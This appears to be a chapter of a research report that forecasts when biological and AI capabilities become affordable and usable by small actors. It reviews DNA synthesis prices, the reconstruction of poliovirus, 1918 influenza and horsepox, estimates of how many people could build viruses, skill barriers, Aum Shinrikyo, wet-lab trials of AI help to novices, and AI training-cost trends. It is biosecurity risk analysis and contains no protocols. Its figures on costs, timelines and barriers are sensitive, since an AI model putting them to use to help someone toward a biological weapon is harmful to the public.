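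That may be changing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Twist Bioscience (TWST) Stock Price, News & Analysis* puts Twist's revenue over the latest twelve months at $459 million, although this includes products for DNA sequencing. The company was still losing about 28 cents for every dollar of sales. Carlson writes that "there is no technological determinism here" and expects the price of synthetic DNA to rise occasionally, either because suppliers can no longer afford their losses or because they have fewer competitors.

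All of this could have been found out in 2009, when oligo prices were already falling slowly. A forecaster who asked suppliers whether they were making money would have had a reason to doubt the trend. The price record alone could not provide that reason. The doubt would have applied only to the long run, since the forecast for 2017 was nearly right.

### Three viruses built from synthetic DNA

The price per base covers only an ingredient, the synthetic DNA. Three published projects give some idea of what people could do with that DNA, and when.

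In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. The genome is about 7,500 bases long. Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues say in *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) that the work took more than two years. Carlson mentioned the project in his 2003 paper. In a passage reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 2.0*, he treated the growth of synthesis capacity as a measure of people's growing ability to manipulate biological systems.

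Three years later Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The third virus was horsepox, a relative of smallpox. David Evans's group at the University of Alberta made it with money from a drug company that wanted a smallpox vaccine. News of the work came out in 2017 and the paper followed in 2018. According to Hofman-Bang and colleagues, the genome was 212,000 bases long, and making the virus took less than six months and cost about $100,000.

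Between poliovirus and horsepox, the length of DNA that a team could turn into a virus in a month rose at least a hundredfold. Over the same years, Carlson's gene price fell 400-fold, from $8 a base to 2 cents. But the price per base was a poor guide to the cost of a whole project. The horsepox project reportedly cost about $100,000, while 212,000 bases at 2 cents each come to about $4,000. Long or difficult pieces of DNA cost more per base than the cheapest ones, and a project also has to pay for staff and a laboratory. A forecast based only on the price per base would have set the crossing date too early for any actor with less than $100,000.

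By 2017, one expert group could do this with $100,000, a sum that many criminal organisations could find. The dates do not show when a beginner could have done the same. All three teams were experienced virologists with well-equipped laboratories, and both of the earlier projects had US government money.

Publication may have mattered more than price. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, calls the wide publicity given to the horsepox work an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm. People disagreed about whether the benefits justified disclosing the work. A team that publishes its results can save the next group years of work, and price data don't show this.

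### How many people could do it?

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known forecast of how far this ability will spread. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he expects that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will have access to the information needed to start new pandemics single-handedly.

Esvelt begins with the people who already have the training. The United States has awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over 20 years. He estimates that at least three times as many scientists in more common fields, such as bioengineering, also work with viruses and could follow the simplest published procedures, which brings the US total to 10,000. The United States trains about a third of such scientists, so the world total is perhaps 30,000.

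What these people lacked in 2022, according to Esvelt, was a target. Nobody knew of a virus that was likely to cause a new pandemic if someone released it. But research projects were trying to find such viruses in animals and planned to publish their genomes, ranked by the threat they posed. Once a project published a convincing candidate, thousands of people would have access to it at once. Esvelt's precedent is the 1918 virus. As soon as its genome was public, he argues, more people could have made it than had the authority to launch nuclear weapons. (He thinks it unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because most people have some immunity to related strains.)

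Esvelt also expects the skills to spread. He writes that typical advances from leading laboratories have taken one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates and others with moderate skills, and 12 or 13 to come within reach of high school students. If that pattern held for making viruses, the number of people able to make them would grow even if universities trained no more virologists.

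Esvelt's forecast is not due until 2032, and it depends on someone identifying a suitable virus. The figure of 30,000 counts people with relevant qualifications, and nobody has tested how many of them would succeed. Some have left research, and much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, but the count also leaves out skilled technicians without doctorates. Esvelt has given the number with varying confidence. The paper says "perhaps 30,000", and its summary says only that more than 1,000 people could assemble a newly identified virus. In an interview for Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus.

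Esvelt's paper reprints a price curve from about 2017 and describes the cost of synthetic DNA as "exponentially falling", which the list prices since 2020 contradict. Correcting the mistake would barely change his estimate. Someone with a doctorate and access to a laboratory could already afford the DNA, so a further fall in price would add few people to the 30,000. In his account, the number jumps when somebody publishes a genome, and nobody could predict that date by extending a price trend.

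### What the lack of attacks can show

Nobody has publicly documented a non-state actor using a synthesised virus as a weapon. Esvelt writes that the world has never faced non-state actors capable of killing millions.

Some of the motive and training existed before the technology did. Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist, joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons programme in 1990 and worked on it until his arrest in 1995. The cult reportedly tried to obtain Ebola virus. Esvelt takes this as strong evidence that people with similar skills, resources and intentions may exist today, but one such person in several decades is weak evidence of how many there are.

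The dates given in earlier warnings based on price have passed. In *New Technologies, Future Weapons*, published by the Heritage Foundation in August 2010, McNeill and Machi noted that synthesis was getting cheaper every year and thought it foreseeable that "malefactors" would be able to engineer new biological weapons by 2020. No such weapon has appeared in public, but that does not prove them wrong, because they forecast only an ability. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that cheaper, outsourced DNA synthesis will make it easier for terrorists to create biological weapons. The absence of attacks does not prove that paper right either. Would-be attackers may have lacked the skill or been put off by suppliers' checks, or hardly anyone may have wanted to try. An attempt that failed in a private laboratory might also have left no public trace.

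The record is too short to rule out much. If attacks came at random at a constant rate, the 24 years without one since the poliovirus paper would exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one attack every eight years. Counting from the horsepox paper in 2018, the record would exclude only rates above one every three years. Even these limits overstate what the record can rule out, because a constant rate is a poor assumption when the number of people with access may be growing. For an attack that could kill millions, a rate of one every twenty years would be intolerable, and the record is consistent with that rate.

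Synthetic DNA has been cheap enough for a well-funded group since at least 2017, and no known attack has followed. This is evidence against the simplest use of a cost curve, which is to expect an attack soon after somebody can afford one.

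## Allowing for skill

Cheap synthetic DNA has not led to attacks, possibly because few people know how to use it. An actor who can afford a technique must still learn the skill, recruit someone who has it or pay a company to do the job. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both when the actor could afford the technique and when people with the actor's training could carry it out. The capability comes within reach on the later of the two dates.

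### How quickly techniques have spread

Gryphon Scientific, a research company, tried to measure how long biological techniques take to reach people with little training. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, Jackson, Sumner and colleagues (2019) traced the histories of 22 techniques that first appeared between 1937 and 2012. They searched scientific papers, company histories and course materials for milestones such as the first time another laboratory repeated the work, the first commercial product for the technique, the first company to offer it as a service and the first university laboratory class to teach it.

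The researchers used their own judgement to rate the skill and money a user would need at each milestone as very high, high, medium or low. Medium skill meant a bachelor's degree or similar experience, and low skill meant nothing beyond secondary school biology. A medium rating for money meant buying some equipment, and a low rating meant working without a laboratory facility.

Other laboratories usually repeated a new technique within a year. The later milestones took much longer, as the medians below show. The median for low skill matches Esvelt's figure for high school students.

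| Milestone | Median for the 22 techniques | Forecast for a technique new in 2020 | Forecast for a technique new in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium skill is enough | 7 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Low skill is enough | 13 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Low money is enough | 12 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Companies sell it as a service | 16 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

Jackson and colleagues made the forecasts by fitting exponential curves to the lags and extending them beyond the data. The curves slope downwards because newer techniques had shorter lags. They conclude that a technique new in 2020 would reach people with little skill or money in less than 4.5 years, and one new in 2030 in less than 3.5 years. With lags that short, a forecaster would seldom need to allow for skill.

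### Have techniques really spread faster?

Jackson and colleagues chose techniques that biologists now use widely, and they could date a milestone only if it had already happened. They could therefore date a milestone for a recent technique only if the technique had spread fast.

This can make the spread of techniques seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose that techniques take 2, 8, 14 or 20 years to reach unskilled users, in equal numbers, and that these lags never change. A researcher looking in 2018 would find all four lags among techniques from 1990, for an average of 11 years. Among techniques from 2008, only those with lags of 2 and 8 years would have reached unskilled users, so the average would be 5 years. The lag would seem to have more than halved. A straight line through the two averages would reach zero in 2023, implying that techniques introduced that year would reach unskilled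 users immediately.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it minor, because the trend holds across the whole period they studied. They are partly right. Selection can remove slow recent techniques from the data but not fast old ones, so it can't explain why the old techniques were all slow. None of the 11 techniques that appeared before 1980 reached people with low skill within ten years, while at least six of the 11 that appeared from 1985 onwards did.

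Jackson and colleagues found no low-skill date for five of the 22 techniques and left those five out of their curve. Counting each missing date as a long lag gives a fairer estimate from their published dates, with a median lag of 24 years for the techniques from before 1980 and 9 years for the later ones. This difference is too large to dismiss, though some of it may come from the search itself. Jackson and colleagues point out that missing evidence makes a milestone look later than it was, and old evidence is probably harder to find online.

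The evidence for further acceleration is much weaker. The four techniques from 1994 to 2000 took between five and nine years to reach low-skilled users. Only three techniques came later, all for editing genes, and two of them have no date for reaching low-skilled users. The third, CRISPR, took four years and became one of the most successful techniques in modern biology. It is the only technique from after 2000 used in the low-skill forecasts for 2020 and 2030.

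Nine years is therefore a safer central estimate than four for a technique that appears now. Even nine may be too short, because all 22 techniques caught on, and many inventions never do.

For the low-skill milestone, Jackson and colleagues count teaching in a university or school laboratory as evidence that people with few resources can use a technique. But students in a class have a teacher, working equipment and tested instructions, and a person working alone and in secret may have none of these.

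### The case that skill is a lasting barrier

Some social scientists think that such forecasts neglect tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes and concluded that the spread of such weapons faces important barriers besides materials and information. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, by Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, builds on that work and distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is advice that an expert could write down but has not. The second is physical skill, which a person gains only through practice. The third belongs to teams and develops when specialists from different fields work together. The internet can supply the first kind, but a person working alone would struggle to get the third.

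Vogel interviewed the scientists who made poliovirus in 2002. One of the hardest steps depended on a skill particular to their laboratory, and nothing in the published instructions indicated that the step was difficult. Someone who bought the same DNA and followed the paper might have failed without knowing why.

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* also draws on studies of beginners. In iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer microorganisms, one student had hoped to learn some laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics. Teams tended to give each task to whoever already knew how to do it, and senior scientists guided them. Amateur biologists in Manchester needed weeks just to learn to transfer small amounts of liquid accurately. Participants at a 2014 workshop held by Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris compared biology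 with aircraft manufacturing, where standard parts have made production more systematic without enabling members of the public to build an airliner.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group that had money but could not turn it into a biological weapon. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, the US military academy, the cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruited scientists. Its most notorious attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed 13 people. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the cult's biological programme as both a failure and the most extensive by any non-state group.

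In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton reconstructed both programmes, partly from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. When the study came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist, and training in one branch of biology does not give hands-on experience in another.

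Aum could afford a biological weapon, on any plausible estimate of the cost, when Endo began in 1990. Five years later it still had no working weapon, so the delay due to skill in this case was at least five years. Nobody knows how much longer the delay would have lasted, because the police ended the programme. The cult also worked before the web was in general use, and had far fewer commercial kits and services to buy than a group would today.

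### Ways around missing skill

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and they and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience in total. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

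Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to misuse does not require it. If they are right, the delay for a determined beginner could be months, but it could be years if that route still involves one undocumented failure of the kind Vogel describes. Their article does not settle this, and publishing the evidence that would settle it could be dangerous.

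The two sides also interpret some of the same evidence differently. Jia and colleagues cite the 7,500 students who join iGEM each year as proof that many people can learn laboratory work. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris studied how the teams work and found that they needed a lot of help. Both observations can be true, and together they suggest that access to a teacher matters more than natural talent.

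Some of this knowledge stops being tacit. Revill and Jefferson write that information technology has partly eroded the barrier. A video can show a hand movement that a written protocol leaves out. Kits remove other steps by supplying ingredients already prepared and tested.

Someone who lacks the skill to use a technique can pay a company to do it. In the Gryphon data, one gene-editing technique from 2001 was on sale as a service after seven years, and another from 2010 after two, though Jackson and colleagues found no evidence that low-skilled people could perform either one themselves. But a seller can refuse an order, a check that doesn't apply to people who learn the technique.

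AI models could act as a patient expert who answers questions at any hour. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Written tests gave this view some support. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an experiment in which 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

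### Testing novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

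The participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told the participants what to achieve but not how. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). These are too few successes to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

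Some secondary results favoured the models. The group using them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group completed the step. Their statistical model, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

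Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial was so small that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but does not rule out an effect large enough to matter for policy.

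Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for forecasts before the results came out, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a 27 per cent success rate with AI, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent, and people with a strong record in forecasting were the closest, with 16 per cent. Perhaps experts forget how hard their own work was to learn. A forecaster who made the same mistake would set the date too early, which is the opposite of the usual error in forecasts of energy costs.

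### Did the novices lack skill, or good advice?

A lack of tacit knowledge may have held the novices back, but the result alone does not prove it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

They looked closely at one core task, which began with a planning step that needed no manual skill. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

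The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect a new trial could show a larger effect. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably an upper estimate, since those who planned correctly may have been more capable in other ways. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed, so hands-on skill was still a barrier.

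The trial's models are now about a year and a half old, and there is little evidence on stronger ones. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection described a small trial of its new model, Beam, in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the evidence for this is weak because the sample was small and included one significant outlier. The trial also could not measure practical skill, because nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

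Professional scientists also seem to get less help from AI with physical work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI heavily but benefiting less from it in the laboratory. (Cyberattacks are different, because a model can do much of the work itself.)

After learning the results of the 2025 trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a repeat with 2026 models to give a 7 per cent success rate, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues later published findings about bad advice, which are a reason to expect somewhat higher rates.

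### Calculating the extra delay

The lags in the Gryphon data start when a technique first appears, so they run at the same time as the fall in price. Adding a nine-year lag to the crossing date would count some years twice. The forecaster should instead take

date within reach = the later of (crossing date) and (first demonstration + skill lag)

In an invented example, a team first demonstrates a capability in 2024, and the capability's cost falls below the actor budget in 2030. The median lags used below are one year for other laboratories and, for techniques since 1985, four years for medium skill and nine years for low skill.

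| Actor's training | Skill lag | Date skill is sufficient | Within reach | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in another laboratory | 1 year | 2025 | 2030 | None |
| Bachelor's degree | 4 years | 2028 | 2030 | None |
| School biology | 9 years | 2033 | 2033 | 3 years |

The delay for the last actor is very uncertain. It disappears under Jackson and colleagues' forecast of 4.3 years and grows to seven years under their overall median of 13 years, so a forecaster should publish the range.

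A project that combines several techniques has to wait for the hardest one, and each extra step is another chance to fail. In the Active Site trial, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at one core task, but only 5 per cent completed all three. The lags that Jackson and colleagues measured for single techniques will therefore be too short for a whole project.

A single date also doesn't show how much people differ in skill. Nine of the 153 novices in the trial, about 6 per cent, completed the core tasks in at most 156 hours of laboratory time, or roughly four working weeks. At that rate, about 30 of 500 such people would have succeeded. Lack of skill greatly reduces the number of people who could use a capability, but it does not prevent everyone from using it until a particular year. If one person could use a weapon to kill millions, the risk depends more on what the few most able people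 can do than on what the median person can do.

The 6 per cent figure does not transfer directly to an attack. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not asking anyone to combine the steps into one project. But a real attacker could practise for years. The figure is best used as a starting point that later trials can correct.

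Forecasters can account for AI help by multiplying that share. For completing all three core tasks, Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives a multiplier of 1.3 (range 0.7 to 2.4), which changes a base of 6 per cent to about 8 per cent (range 4 to 14). These figures are for models from mid-2025, and a forecaster who uses them for later models will probably underestimate the help available.

The correction is safest for a lone beginner and least safe for a group, because a group needs only one member with the right experience. Recruiting that person would move the group from the bottom row of the table to the top.

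## Estimating when an AI capability becomes cheap to train

Cheaper chips and better algorithms (including better training data) reduce the cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of performance, and the two gains multiply. If hardware improves 1.5-fold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, the cost falls by a factor of 4.5. In the crossing formula, μ is the sum of the logarithms of the two rates. Researchers roughly agree about hardware, but their estimates for algorithms differ so much that the same capability could come within an actor's budget in one year or four years.

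### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combined sales and price data for 24 AI chips in *Chip performance per dollar*. It found that the average dollar spent on these chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. Earlier studies found that performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is about 41 per cent a year.

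Performance per dollar has recently grown in bursts. It rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend beyond mid-2024 would have predicted much slower progress than followed.

The amount of computing performance a dollar buys also depends on the buyer. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with American export controls, and in 2025 it gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the company's mainstream H100. If performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, that gap equals almost three years of progress. Epoch AI also used purchase prices, whereas a small group would probably rent chips.

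### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates usually start from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which people usually round to three. The 95 per cent range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly gives the rate of improvement as two- to sixfold a year.

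Aaron Scher argued for a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher used models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For each of a series of scores on the index, Scher found each model that reached it with less training computation than any before it, and drew a line through these models. A weighted average of the slopes gave a sixtyfold improvement a year, and the median gave sixteenfold.

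As a check, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later model scored higher and took about a tenth of the computation to train, equivalent to a roughly fortyfold reduction per year. But it produced much more text while reasoning towards its answers and cost more to run, which offset some of the saving in training.

Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a method like Scher's, which it calls "quite unreliable", as a cross-check and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho no longer defends the threefold figure as a description of all training. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

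The table shows what these rates mean for a capability that costs $10 million to train today and an actor with $100,000, if hardware keeps improving by 49 per cent a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Yearly fall in cost | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 study | 4.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 24-fold | 1.5 years |
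| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 89-fold | 1.0 years |

The dispute over the rate matters more when the cost has further to fall. If a capability costs $100 million to train now, a person with $10,000 can afford to train it in 6.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.1 years at the sixtyfold rate.

### Why the estimates differ

Ho's 2024 study covered only pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Scher's scores also reflect post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Much recent progress has come from post-training, so a rate that leaves it out is probably too low for current models.

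In distillation, developers train a small model partly on the output of a larger one, so the small model needs far less computation of its own. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its parent model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the parent's training computation. That is a saving of thirtyfold or more, but it excludes the computation used to train the parent. A forecaster should count the saving if the actor training the small model can get output from the larger one, and leave it out if the larger model's developer can prevent that.

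Scher measured catching up, or how cheaply developers can repeat what a model has already done. Other researchers study how much algorithmic progress helps the leading developers do something new. Catching up may well be faster, because later developers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the first model. The rate of catching up is the right one for estimating a crossing date.

The data are also sparse. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall 240-million-fold in a year. That rate is implausible, but a less extreme pair of models can distort a trend line without anyone noticing. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

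Some apparent agreement between estimates is accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times between six and eight months. One is Ho's figure for pre-training, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models, not training them.

### Do small developers gain as much as large ones?

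All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. In their smallest tests, the Transformer and other innovations together cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from each change would have given 21.7, so this method overstates the total.

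The Transformer's advantage grew with model size. Extended to about 10²² FLOP, the results imply a total saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. That amount of compute matches the trend for notable models in 2023, though the largest training runs that year used far more. The move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of the saving on a logarithmic scale. For a very small model, trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the saving over ten years may have been only about twentyfold, less than the gain from hardware.

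The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. But another team, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They found that some improvements gave savings of up to 3.5-fold in small models, while others made small models worse and helped only as the models grew. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of that team, attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain to the second kind.

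If this is right, someone with $1,000 benefits less from new algorithms than a company with $100 million. A rate measured on large models would then give too early a date for when an individual could afford to train the capability. Ho thinks both scale and better data explain the rapid progress, and gains from data may be easier to transfer to small models.

Secrecy could also hold small developers back. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, below the frontier, methods private to one developer matter about as much for efficiency as methods that everyone shares. If efficiency improves threefold a year and half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, stays private, outsiders improve only about 1.7-fold a year until the private methods leak or outsiders rediscover them.

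### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help rich developers as well as poor ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an *access effect*, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, in which each actor gets better performance for the same money.

Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The cost fell at least 200-fold in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. The access effect means that a student with $5 could train the program that had cost $1,000. The performance effect means that a laboratory that still had $1,000 could train something that would have cost about $200,000 in 2017.

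The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can warn everyone else. If budgets stay constant and everyone has equal access to better methods, the warning time between two developers is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger budget to the smaller, divided by μ. At the ImageNet rate, a developer spending $100 million would reach a capability 3.5 years before a company spending $1 million and 7 years before a person spending $10,000. If algorithms instead gave a sixtyfold gain each year, as in the last row of the table above, those warning times would shrink to about one year and two years.

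These figures assume that the leading developer notices the capability immediately and tells others. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may miss a dangerous capability until the model is widely available. They want governments to require large developers to test for such capabilities and share the results. A developer that finds it cannot control its model might refuse to release it, but falling costs would eventually let others train a similar one.

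The performance effect might also help with defence. By the time an individual can train a model that finds software flaws, the leader should have a better one that has already found them. This works less well if further improvement stops making models more useful, because followers then catch up. It may also fail in biology, where designing something harmful could be easier than finding a cure, even with a better model.

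Some dangerous models may be cheap to train from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or roughly $1,000 of computation at Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's price. GPT-3 took a thousand times as much. If a harmful model were as cheap to train as AlphaFold, the biggest spenders would have no head start on it, and regulators would get no warning from a cost curve.

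### When the leader's advantage peaks

Pilz and colleagues did not estimate how far ahead the leader would be. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson did, using the finding that extra computation brings diminishing returns. Their measure is *loss*, which shows how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. With C as the training computation in FLOP, they use

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation removes the final 1.7. The rest shrinks by about 30 per cent each time the computation grows tenfold.

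They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends more every year. Let h, a and i be the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's investment. Both developers benefit from h and a, but only the leader benefits from i. With C₀ as the computation that $1,000 buys at the start, the leader's advantage after t years is

advantage = 1070 × [((ha)^t C₀)^(−α) − ((hai)^t C₀)^(−α)]

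where α is the exponent, 0.155. The advantage starts at zero, grows as the leader's spending pulls ahead, and shrinks once the leader has little loss left to remove. It peaks at

peak time in years = ln[ln(hai) / ln(ha)] / (α ln i)

The paper uses yearly growth factors of 1.4 for hardware (h), 2.8 for algorithms (a) and 3.57 for investment (i), so ln(ha) is 1.37, ln(hai) is 2.64 and ln(i) is 1.27. The ratio of ln(hai) to ln(ha) is 1.93, and its logarithm is 0.66. Dividing 0.66 by 0.155 × 1.27 shows that the leader's advantage in loss peaks after about 3.3 years. The leader is then spending about $70,000 and is ahead by 0.20. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million and is ahead by only 0.09.

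The date depends heavily on the exponent. An older estimate of 0.057 puts the peak after about 9 years (the paper rounds this to 10). According to the paper, $1,000 last bought a leading model in 2017, so the peak came in 2020 with the newer exponent and comes in 2026 with the older one. The investment figure has held up well, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. With that figure, the latest hardware trend and a tenfold gain from algorithms, the newer exponent gives a peak after 2 years.

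Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the period of large advantage a "governance window", because regulators can concentrate on a few developers while it lasts. They add that it lets a small group accumulate power. Their window depends on the difference in quality between two models, unlike a crossing date, which is when an actor reaches one fixed, dangerous level of capability.

The warning can grow even while the leader's advantage in loss shrinks. Suppose a capability needs a thousand times the starting computation, measured in the operations that the original algorithms would have used. By the same equations, the leader reaches it after 2.6 years and the developer with $1,000 after 5.1, a warning of 2.4 years. If the capability needs a million times the starting computation, the leader takes 5.2 years and the other developer 10.1, a warning of 4.9 years, even though the leader's advantage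 in loss has been shrinking since year 3.3. The warning keeps growing until the leader's spending stops growing. A small difference in loss therefore does not mean that dangerous capabilities spread quickly.

### What the model leaves out

Loss measures how well a model imitates human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for newer methods, in which models learn from trial and error or from data that other models generate. These methods change what a model learns, and its performance need not stop at human level. This is a serious limitation of their result because such training is now routine.

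A small difference in loss can also decide a contest. A slightly faster runner wins nearly every race, and a slightly better hacking model might beat a slightly worse defence most of the time. Similarly, when a model must get every step of a long task right, a small advantage at each step compounds, and the leader stays ahead for longer.

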